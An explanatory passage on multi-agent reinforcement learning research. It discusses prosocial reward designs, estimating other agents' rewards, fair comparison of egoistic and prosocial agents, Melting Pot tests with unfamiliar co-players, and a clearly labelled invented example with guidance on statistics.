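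The first two versions failed largely because of how Yoshida and Man set up the reward. The Partner in the food-sharing game can never return a favour, so information about its hunger is useless to an egoist. Staying alive also earns no reward, because an agent's undiscounted rewards add up to the difference between its drive at the start and at the end. An egoist that earned a point for each step of play would have had a selfish reason to feed the Partner, since the episode ends for both if the Partner starves. The experiments therefore do not show that self-regulation can never lead to helping.

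"Coupling" is also a slightly misleading word, because the Partner's hunger only enters the Possessor's training reward and doesn't lower the Possessor's energy. In that reward, it has half the weight of the Possessor's own drive. This is the usual weighted sum with a weight of 1/3 on others, applied to needs instead of points.

In the first experiments, the simulation supplied the Partner's true energy. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) replaced it with an estimate. Each agent displays an "expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed network computes from its energy. The Possessor observes its own energy and expressions, so it can train a second network to estimate energy from expressions. It then applies this network to the Partner's expressions and adds half the Partner's estimated drive to its own. Agents learned to help as they became better at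 reading the expressions.

A Possessor can read a Partner's hunger from its expression because both agents use the same network to produce expressions. It would misread a Partner that showed hunger differently. The agents also cannot control their expressions, so a well-fed Partner cannot pretend to be hungry.

### Altruism or relief

A coupled Possessor lowers its own drive when it feeds its Partner, so its behaviour can be described as relieving its own distress, with the Partner's recovery only a means to that end. Psychologists have asked whether people, too, help others in order to relieve their own distress, and one study that Kong and colleagues cite is titled "Altruism or psychological escape".

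Every reinforcement learning agent maximises its own training reward, so the fact that helping lowers the agent's own drive doesn't settle whether its motivation is egoistic or prosocial. A more useful test is to offer the agent a way to end its distress without helping. Suppose the Possessor could look away, which would remove the Partner's drive from its own. When the Partner's energy is low, looking away would lower the Possessor's drive by about 1.50, while feeding the Partner would lower it by about 1.47. An agent trained on that reward would learn to look away. If the reward still depended on the Partner's actual energy when the Possessor looked away, looking away would achieve nothing and the agent would go on helping.

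Yoshida and Man gave their agents no such action. Feeding the Partner was the only way to reduce the Partner's share of the drive, so both descriptions predict the same behaviour. The version with expressions is more open to the relief interpretation, because its reward depends on how the Partner appears. If the Possessor could hide the Partner's face or make it look content, the Possessor would earn the same reward as it does by feeding the Partner. On either description, the reward rises with the Partner's welfare, so the agents count as prosocial in the sense used here. But their help is reliable only to the extent that the signal in the reward reflects the Partner's real condition.

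### Judging others' outcomes by one's own

Mohamed and colleagues apply a similar idea to the standard social dilemmas. During training, each agent receives its co-players' observations and actions but only its own reward. It uses them as follows:

1. It trains a model to predict its own reward from what it saw, what it did and what it saw next.
2. It applies this model to a co-player's experience, which gives an estimate of what it would have earned in the co-player's place.
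3. It keeps a fading total of these estimates for each co-player.
4. It uses these totals in an ordinary social preference, such as inequity aversion or simple benevolence, which rewards it when others do well.

For example, if an agent has learned that eating an apple earns 1 point, it credits a co-player that eats one with 1 point. The agent stores its own rewarded experiences and keeps training on them, because an agent that switched to cleaning full-time might otherwise forget how many points an apple earns.

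The researchers tried two ways of using the estimates. The first adds the social preference to the training reward, and it worked better for inequity aversion. The second leaves the reward alone but changes how strongly the agent reinforces each action, depending partly on whether things went better or worse than expected for the others at that moment. It was the safer choice for benevolence. The researchers also tested a look-ahead, which credits a co-player with the return the agent would expect in that co-player's position. For example, a co-player that is cleaning is credited with the apples that will soon grow for it, even though it has earned nothing yet.

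In a five-player Escape Room, where three agents must pull a lever so that the other two can leave, egoists never learned to escape. The best agents with estimated rewards reached the maximum total of 17, as did those with true rewards. The table shows average results for the other two games over eight runs, with five agents in Clean Up and seven in Commons Harvest:

| Agents | Clean Up: total | Clean Up: poorest agent | Harvest: total | Harvest: poorest agent |
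|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoists | 248 | 5.4 | 211 | 27.9 |
| Benevolence, true rewards | 1,530 | 0.0 | 657 | 0.6 |
| Benevolence, estimated rewards | 1,286 | 83.1 | 416 | 8.5 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 95.9 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity aversion, estimated rewards and look-ahead | 1,353 | 251.5 | 271 | 0.3 |

In Clean Up, agents that estimated others' rewards cooperated about as well as those that saw the true rewards. Inequity-averse agents with estimates earned more than those with true rewards, and each did roughly a fifth of the cleaning and ate a fifth of the apples. The look-ahead seems to explain their higher earnings, since it doubled their return and they would have earned less than the agents with true rewards without it.

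In Commons Harvest, benevolent agents that used true rewards had a clear advantage in total return, though one agent took about 560 of the 657 points. Inequity-averse agents had a large negative total because they fined each other, and this total varied enormously between runs. The poorest agent's return was highest, at 31.2, in a control that ignored the other agents and only rescaled each agent's own reward, so an even division in this game is weak evidence of concern for others.

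Escape Room has a different fairness problem, because the same agents lost reward by pulling the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a record of everyone's estimated returns across episodes and reduced the reward of agents that had been ahead. The agents then shared the loss, but total reward fell by about a quarter because they didn't coordinate. Each of the five agents pulled the lever on the first step about 35% of the time, so exactly three pulled it in only 18% of episodes.

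The method became less reliable when agents saw only a 15 × 15 window of the map. Benevolent agents still earned about 1,280 points in Clean Up, but inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead earned nothing. Their reward estimates still had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards. The look-ahead caused the failure by misjudging positions on parts of the map that the agent couldn't see. Adding it to agents with true rewards also reduced their return to zero.

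The estimates could be this accurate because all the agents earned the same reward for the same events, so a good model of an agent's own reward was largely a model of everyone else's too. In a further test, two of the five agents in Clean Up valued an apple at 2 points instead of 1, which their co-players could not detect. Agents that used estimated rewards still divided returns more evenly than agents that saw the true ones. But even the agents that saw the true values didn't take them into account when dividing the apples, so the test can't show whether judging others by one's own values does harm. Mohamed and colleagues also did not test agents that earn rewards for entirely different events.

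The agents still had access to everything their co-players observed and did during training. The method answers the objection about private rewards, but it relies on other information that may be just as private. For example, rival carmakers that keep their reward functions secret are unlikely to share their cars' camera recordings.

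## How to compare egoistic and prosocial agents fairly

By definition, an egoist and a prosocial agent differ only in their training reward, but in experiments they often differ in other ways. The prosocial agent may see its co-players' rewards when the egoist does not, its designer may have tried many weights for the social term before picking one, and the social term may provide reward on steps where the egoist receives none. Any of these differences can improve the prosocial agent's results independently of its concern for others.

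### What to report and what to keep equal

Egoistic and prosocial agents should be compared by environmental reward because their training rewards have different scales. If five agents earn 10 points each from the environment, an agent trained on the group's total receives a training reward of 50 and an egoist receives 10, though both did equally well.

A social term can also move the agent's own return and the collective return in opposite directions. Reporting only the collective return can hide the fact that others are exploiting a cooperative agent, while the agent's own return doesn't show its effect on the other agents. A measure of equality helps show whether a gain went to the whole group or to a few agents.

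Equal tuning matters because a prosocial reward has at least one extra number to choose, such as the weight on other agents' rewards. Suppose a designer tries twenty weights that are all equally good, with one run each, and results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-scoring weight will on average look about 19 points better than it is. An egoist trained once gets no such boost. The fair procedure is to give the egoist as many trials, for example over its learning rate or exploration, and then measure both winners on fresh runs.

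The goal of the tuning also matters, because settings chosen for collective return may favour prosocial agents. McKee and colleagues, for example, chose their orientation penalty based on the results of uniform altruists. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) tuned for both the collective return of agents trained together and the individual return of agents trained to exploit a test group. They did not use the final test scores for tuning.

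Their results also show that a seemingly minor setting can matter a lot. The weakest of three algorithms in the 2021 version of the suite became the strongest in the 2022 version, and they think this was mainly because of an added component that rescales rewards during learning. A social term also changes the scale of the reward, so egoistic and prosocial agents need the same rescaling.

Egoistic and prosocial agents need the same number of training steps, and enough of them for results to level off. A prosocial agent with a noisy reward may improve late, while egoistic agents may cooperate early and then stop.

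If the prosocial agent observes its co-players' rewards, the egoist should observe them too, since it could use them to work out who is overharvesting. Mohamed and colleagues varied this information separately from social preference by giving agents with the same preference either true or estimated rewards.

### Motivation or feedback

Even with all this held equal, a social term can help by making restraint worth more to the agent than it would be to an egoist, or by giving the agent an early signal that helps it discover a policy that would have raised its own points anyway. Hughes and colleagues found that their envy and guilt penalties stopped helping when they arrived late, which suggests that early feedback mattered a great deal.

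A change in motivation can change which policy would earn the highest training return under perfect learning, whereas a change in feedback only makes that policy easier to find.

It is possible to give an egoist extra feedback without changing its motivation. The designer chooses a function Φ that rates each state, and adds this bonus at every step:

bonus = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The discounted sum of the bonuses is

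(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = −Φ₀

provided Φ is zero once the episode has ended. Everything but the rating of the starting state cancels out. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, whatever the co-players do, and the best policy stays the same.

In Commons Harvest, Φ could be 0.1 for each apple on the trees. With ten apples and γ = 0.99, leaving them alone gives a bonus of 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01, and eating one gives 0.99 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.109. The agent loses about 0.1 points when it eats an apple, and later bonuses make up for the loss. If egoists with this bonus preserve the orchard as well as prosocial agents do, then preserving it did not require concern for others.

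The opposite control delivers the social term late, which removes the early feedback but keeps the motivation. Discounting would make the delayed term a weaker motivation, so the designer has to scale it up. At γ = 0.99, a term that arrives 100 steps late must be 2.7 times as large to keep the same discounted value.

A third control replaces the social term with one recorded in a different episode. The agent gets extra rewards of the usual size and frequency, but they don't depend on how it affects its current co-players. If the recorded term still helps, the benefit comes from something like added noise or a change of scale. Mohamed and colleagues tested the effect of scale separately by rescaling each agent's own reward.

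| Training reward | Others' welfare changes the best policy | Early, informative feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | no | no |
| Own points and the bonus from Φ | no | yes |
| Own points and a social term | yes | yes |
| Own points and a delayed social term | yes | no |
| Own points and a social term from another episode | no | no |

A failure in the fourth row would be ambiguous, because delayed rewards are hard to learn from no matter whose welfare they track. The experimenter can test whether the delay is to blame by delaying an agent's own points by the same number of steps in a one-player version of the game. If the agent still learns well, the delay alone probably does not explain the failure.

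Another check, which needs no further training, is to place the egoist and the prosocial agent in turn among the same fixed co-players and compare the return each earns for itself. If the prosocial agent earns more, the egoist has not learned to maximize its own return, as happened to egoists in Externality Mushrooms.

### Melting Pot's test with strangers

Agents that train together may learn habits that work only within their group. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduces a suite that tests agents with co-players they have never met. Their example is a maker of self-driving cars that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic.

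The protocol works as follows:

1. Researchers train a group of agents on a game by any method they like. Agents may use their co-players' rewards and observations during training, but these are not available in the test.
2. The agents stop learning.
3. The test fills some places in the game with agents drawn at random from the trained group, called focal agents, and the rest with unfamiliar bots, called the background population.
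4. The score is the average environmental return of the focal agents.

The focal agents are the majority in "resident" tests and the minority in "visitor" tests. A third kind of test fills every place with copies of one agent to find out what happens if everybody behaves as it does. Because the test draws agents at random, a group can't rely on one particular member to do all the cleaning.

The bots are also trained agents, but their rewards are chosen to produce a particular behaviour, sometimes combined with simple rules. For example, one bot in Clean Up cleans only while another player is cleaning.

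The 2021 version had 21 games and about 85 tests. Leibo and colleagues trained three algorithms on each agent's own points and, except in zero-sum games, also on the group's average. These are returns per focal agent for V-MPO, the algorithm with the best average score:

| Game | Who plays in the test | Selfish training | Prosocial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | eight agents that trained together | 7.3 | 18.6 |
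| | one, with seven cooperators | 21.3 | 6.0 |
| | six, with two defectors | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| | one, with seven bots that retaliate after two defections | 33.3 | 10.1 |
| Commons Harvest, open | sixteen agents that trained together | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| | fourteen, with two overharvesters | 16.2 | 24.5 |
| | ten, with six overharvesters | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| Clean Up | seven agents that trained together | 0.0 | 188.6 |
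| | three, with four cleaners | 280.5 | 354.5 |
| | four, with three free-riders | 0.0 | 28.4 |
| | seven copies of one agent | 0.9 | 13.5 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players walk around collecting "cooperate" or "defect" tokens, which determine what they play when they meet. Prosocial agents did much better among themselves, but selfish agents earned more in most tests with strangers. Defection remained profitable even against bots that retaliate. Each tolerated one defection, so a visitor could exploit several of them before they all turned against it. Bots that retaliated after a single defection reduced the selfish visitor's return to 24.1, still well above the prosocial visitor's 9.1.

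Commons Harvest shows most clearly how an agent's earnings depend on the other players. In groups of their own kind, prosocial agents earned four times as much as selfish ones, but the advantage shrank when two of the sixteen players overharvested and disappeared when six did.

Leibo and colleagues attribute some of the prosocial agents' poor results with strangers to exploitation, because these agents had only learned to cooperate. Exploitation can't be the only cause, since a prosocial visitor among seven cooperators earned 6.0, a third of what it earned at home, though none of the seven was trying to exploit it. The visitor may have depended on habits of moving and meeting that strangers did not share.

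In Clean Up, the selfish visitors' scores probably reflect a lack of practice. With four bots cleaning the river, even an egoist should just eat apples, yet selfish agents earned less than prosocial ones under two of the three algorithms. The selfish groups had earned nothing in training because nobody kept the river clean, so they had little chance to practise harvesting. The last row of the table shows a weakness of the prosocial group. Its members had divided the work between them, so copies of a single member could not do both jobs.

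Prosocial training did worse than selfish training on average across the suite. That average depends on the choice of games. Many are coordination problems or puzzles rather than social dilemmas, and prosocial agents sometimes failed to learn them. The main score also doesn't measure what the focal agents do for others. In a separate analysis of tests where bots were at least half the players, the bots usually earned more alongside prosocial agents, with little effect on equality among them. Prosocial training could therefore lower the score and still leave the other players better off.

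### Results since 2021

The second version of the suite has over 50 games and 250 tests. Agapiou and colleagues again found that prosocial agents did worse on average but best in several dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, Clean Up and two versions of Commons Harvest. They conclude that to do well everywhere, an agent would have to balance self-interest and concern for others according to the circumstances.

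They also warn about the suite's rescaled scores, in which the worst agent in a test gets 0 and the best gets 1. In the Coin Game, an agent that moves at random earns a large negative return, so every trained agent appears to do well by comparison, even though none had learned to cooperate.

In the 2023 Melting Pot Contest, outside teams submitted agents for four of the games. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best earlier baseline on 51 unseen tests. The winning entry was a set of hand-written rules for each game.

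High-scoring teams often left the background bots with low returns. In one episode, two focal agents removed the only bot from the game and then divided its territory. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that several measures of welfare would have discouraged such behaviour better than focal return alone.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the Melting Pot entries. They used labels for the social abilities each test requires, such as reciprocity or following a convention, to estimate how well each entry did with and without those requirements. The top entries did especially well where none of these abilities was needed, and some lower-ranked entries did better at reciprocity and following conventions. The labels are crude because each is either present or absent, and some apply to few tests. Still, the analysis is another reason not to treat a high Melting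 Pot score as evidence of prosocial behaviour.

The contest can't show whether prosocial rewards help, because the entries differed in almost every way. One team trained its agents on the sum of their rewards. In two games, these agents developed what Trivedi and colleagues call negative behaviours when they had no competitors, so the team added players that only collected.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a successor contest that applies the same kind of test to language-model agents, measuring whether they keep cooperating with unfamiliar partners. The contest does not compare agents trained on egoistic and prosocial rewards.

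### An invented comparison

The following design and all its numbers are invented. Five players share an orchard. The experimenter trains ten groups of egoists on their own points and ten groups of prosocial agents on the average of all five players' points. Both kinds use the same network, observations, training time and tuning budget.

After training, all agents stop learning. The experimenter then tests one agent at a time with four co-players from other training runs. These co-players are all egoistic, all prosocial, or two of each.

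Suppose everybody earns 20 points if nobody holds back. Each prosocial agent in the group leaves enough apples to add 10 points to every player's return, its own included, but gives up 15 points to do so. The results would be:

| Co-players | Agent tested | Its return | Co-players' average | Collective return | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four egoists | egoist | 20 | 20 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Four egoists | prosocial | 15 | 30 | 135 | 0.91 |
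| Two of each | egoist | 40 | 32.5 | 170 | 0.89 |
| Two of each | prosocial | 35 | 42.5 | 205 | 0.91 |
| Four prosocial agents | egoist | 60 | 45 | 240 | 0.95 |
| Four prosocial agents | prosocial | 55 | 55 | 275 | 1.00 |

Whatever the other four agents are, replacing an egoist with a prosocial agent raises the collective return by 35 points and lowers the return of the agent in that position by 5. Five prosocial agents earn 55 points each, while five egoists earn only 20 each. An experimenter who compared only these uniform groups would report that prosocial motivation raises each agent's return by 35 points. This is true if all five agents change together, but an agent that changes alone loses 5 points.

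Comparing agents within a mixed group gives a third answer. In the third row, the egoists earn 40 each and the two prosocial agents earn 25 each, a gap of 15. This gap overstates what a prosocial agent would gain by becoming an egoist. Its return would rise by only 5, to 30, because everyone, including the agent itself, would lose the benefit of its contribution.

Training reward would be misleading here as well. A prosocial agent among four egoists earns only 15 points, but its training reward is 135 / 5 = 27. An egoist in its place would have a training reward of 20.

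The design still does not separate the effects of motivation from those of feedback. To separate them, the experimenter would add groups of egoists that receive the bonus from Φ and groups of agents whose social term is delayed, and give them the same tests as the other groups.

### Runs and spread

Each training run starts from a different random seed, which affects the initial network and the agents' early experience. Small early differences can determine whether a group ends up cooperating, so the reliability of a comparison depends on the number of independent runs. Five agents from one group count as one run because they learned from each other. Playing 80 more episodes with the same trained agents gives a more precise score for those agents but doesn't show what another run would have produced.

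Published comparisons often use few training runs. Leibo and colleagues (2021) trained each algorithm once per game, and Agapiou and colleagues trained each one three times. *RPM* (2022), a study of a new training method for Melting Pot, used three seeds for that method and four for the others.

As a rough guide, the number of runs needed for each kind of agent is

16 × (standard deviation between runs / difference to detect)²

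Suppose that in the invented experiment an agent's own return has a standard deviation of 8 points between runs. An 80% chance of detecting the loss of 5 points, at the usual 5% significance level, then requires about 40 runs with each kind of agent. If the collective return has a standard deviation of 20, the same chance of detecting the gain of 35 requires only six or seven, allowing for the small sample. With ten runs of each kind, the experimenter would probably detect the group's gain but miss the individual's loss.

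Averages can also hide two different outcomes. If eight of ten groups earn 275 and two strip the orchard and earn nothing, the mean is 220, which no group earned. *CoDreamer* (2024), which tests agents that communicate, reports the median and the interquartile mean alongside the mean, with 95% confidence intervals. The interquartile mean leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results. This limits the effect of a single unusual run, but in this example it would also exclude both collapses and give 275. When groups either succeed or fail, plotting every run is more informative than any average.

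### What a grid game can say about other settings

Melting Pot tests agents with unfamiliar co-players in a familiar game. *CoDreamer* tests its agents only in the original games and without unfamiliar co-players, because it studies cooperative performance rather than behaviour with strangers. Neither test shows how agents would behave under new rules.

The sizes of the effects depend on the game's parameters. Prosocial agents earned four times as much as selfish ones in one version of Commons Harvest, but a different regrowth rate or number of players could change that ratio. The finding that their advantage shrinks as overharvesters join is more useful in other settings because it has an explanation. Restraint raises rewards only if others leave the spared apples alone. A researcher studying a fishery could check whether the same condition holds there.

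A score may also reflect something other than the ability it seems to measure. In one of Melting Pot's cooking tests, an agent that moved at random beat every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of competent bots. Repeating a comparison with other maps, group sizes and algorithms makes misleading scores easier to notice.

A study that makes claims about people needs to include human co-players. Du and colleagues write that an agent meeting strangers has to cooperate with those who reciprocate, resist those who exploit it and adapt to unfamiliar conventions. Bots can test each of these skills, but only against behaviour that a designer thought to include.
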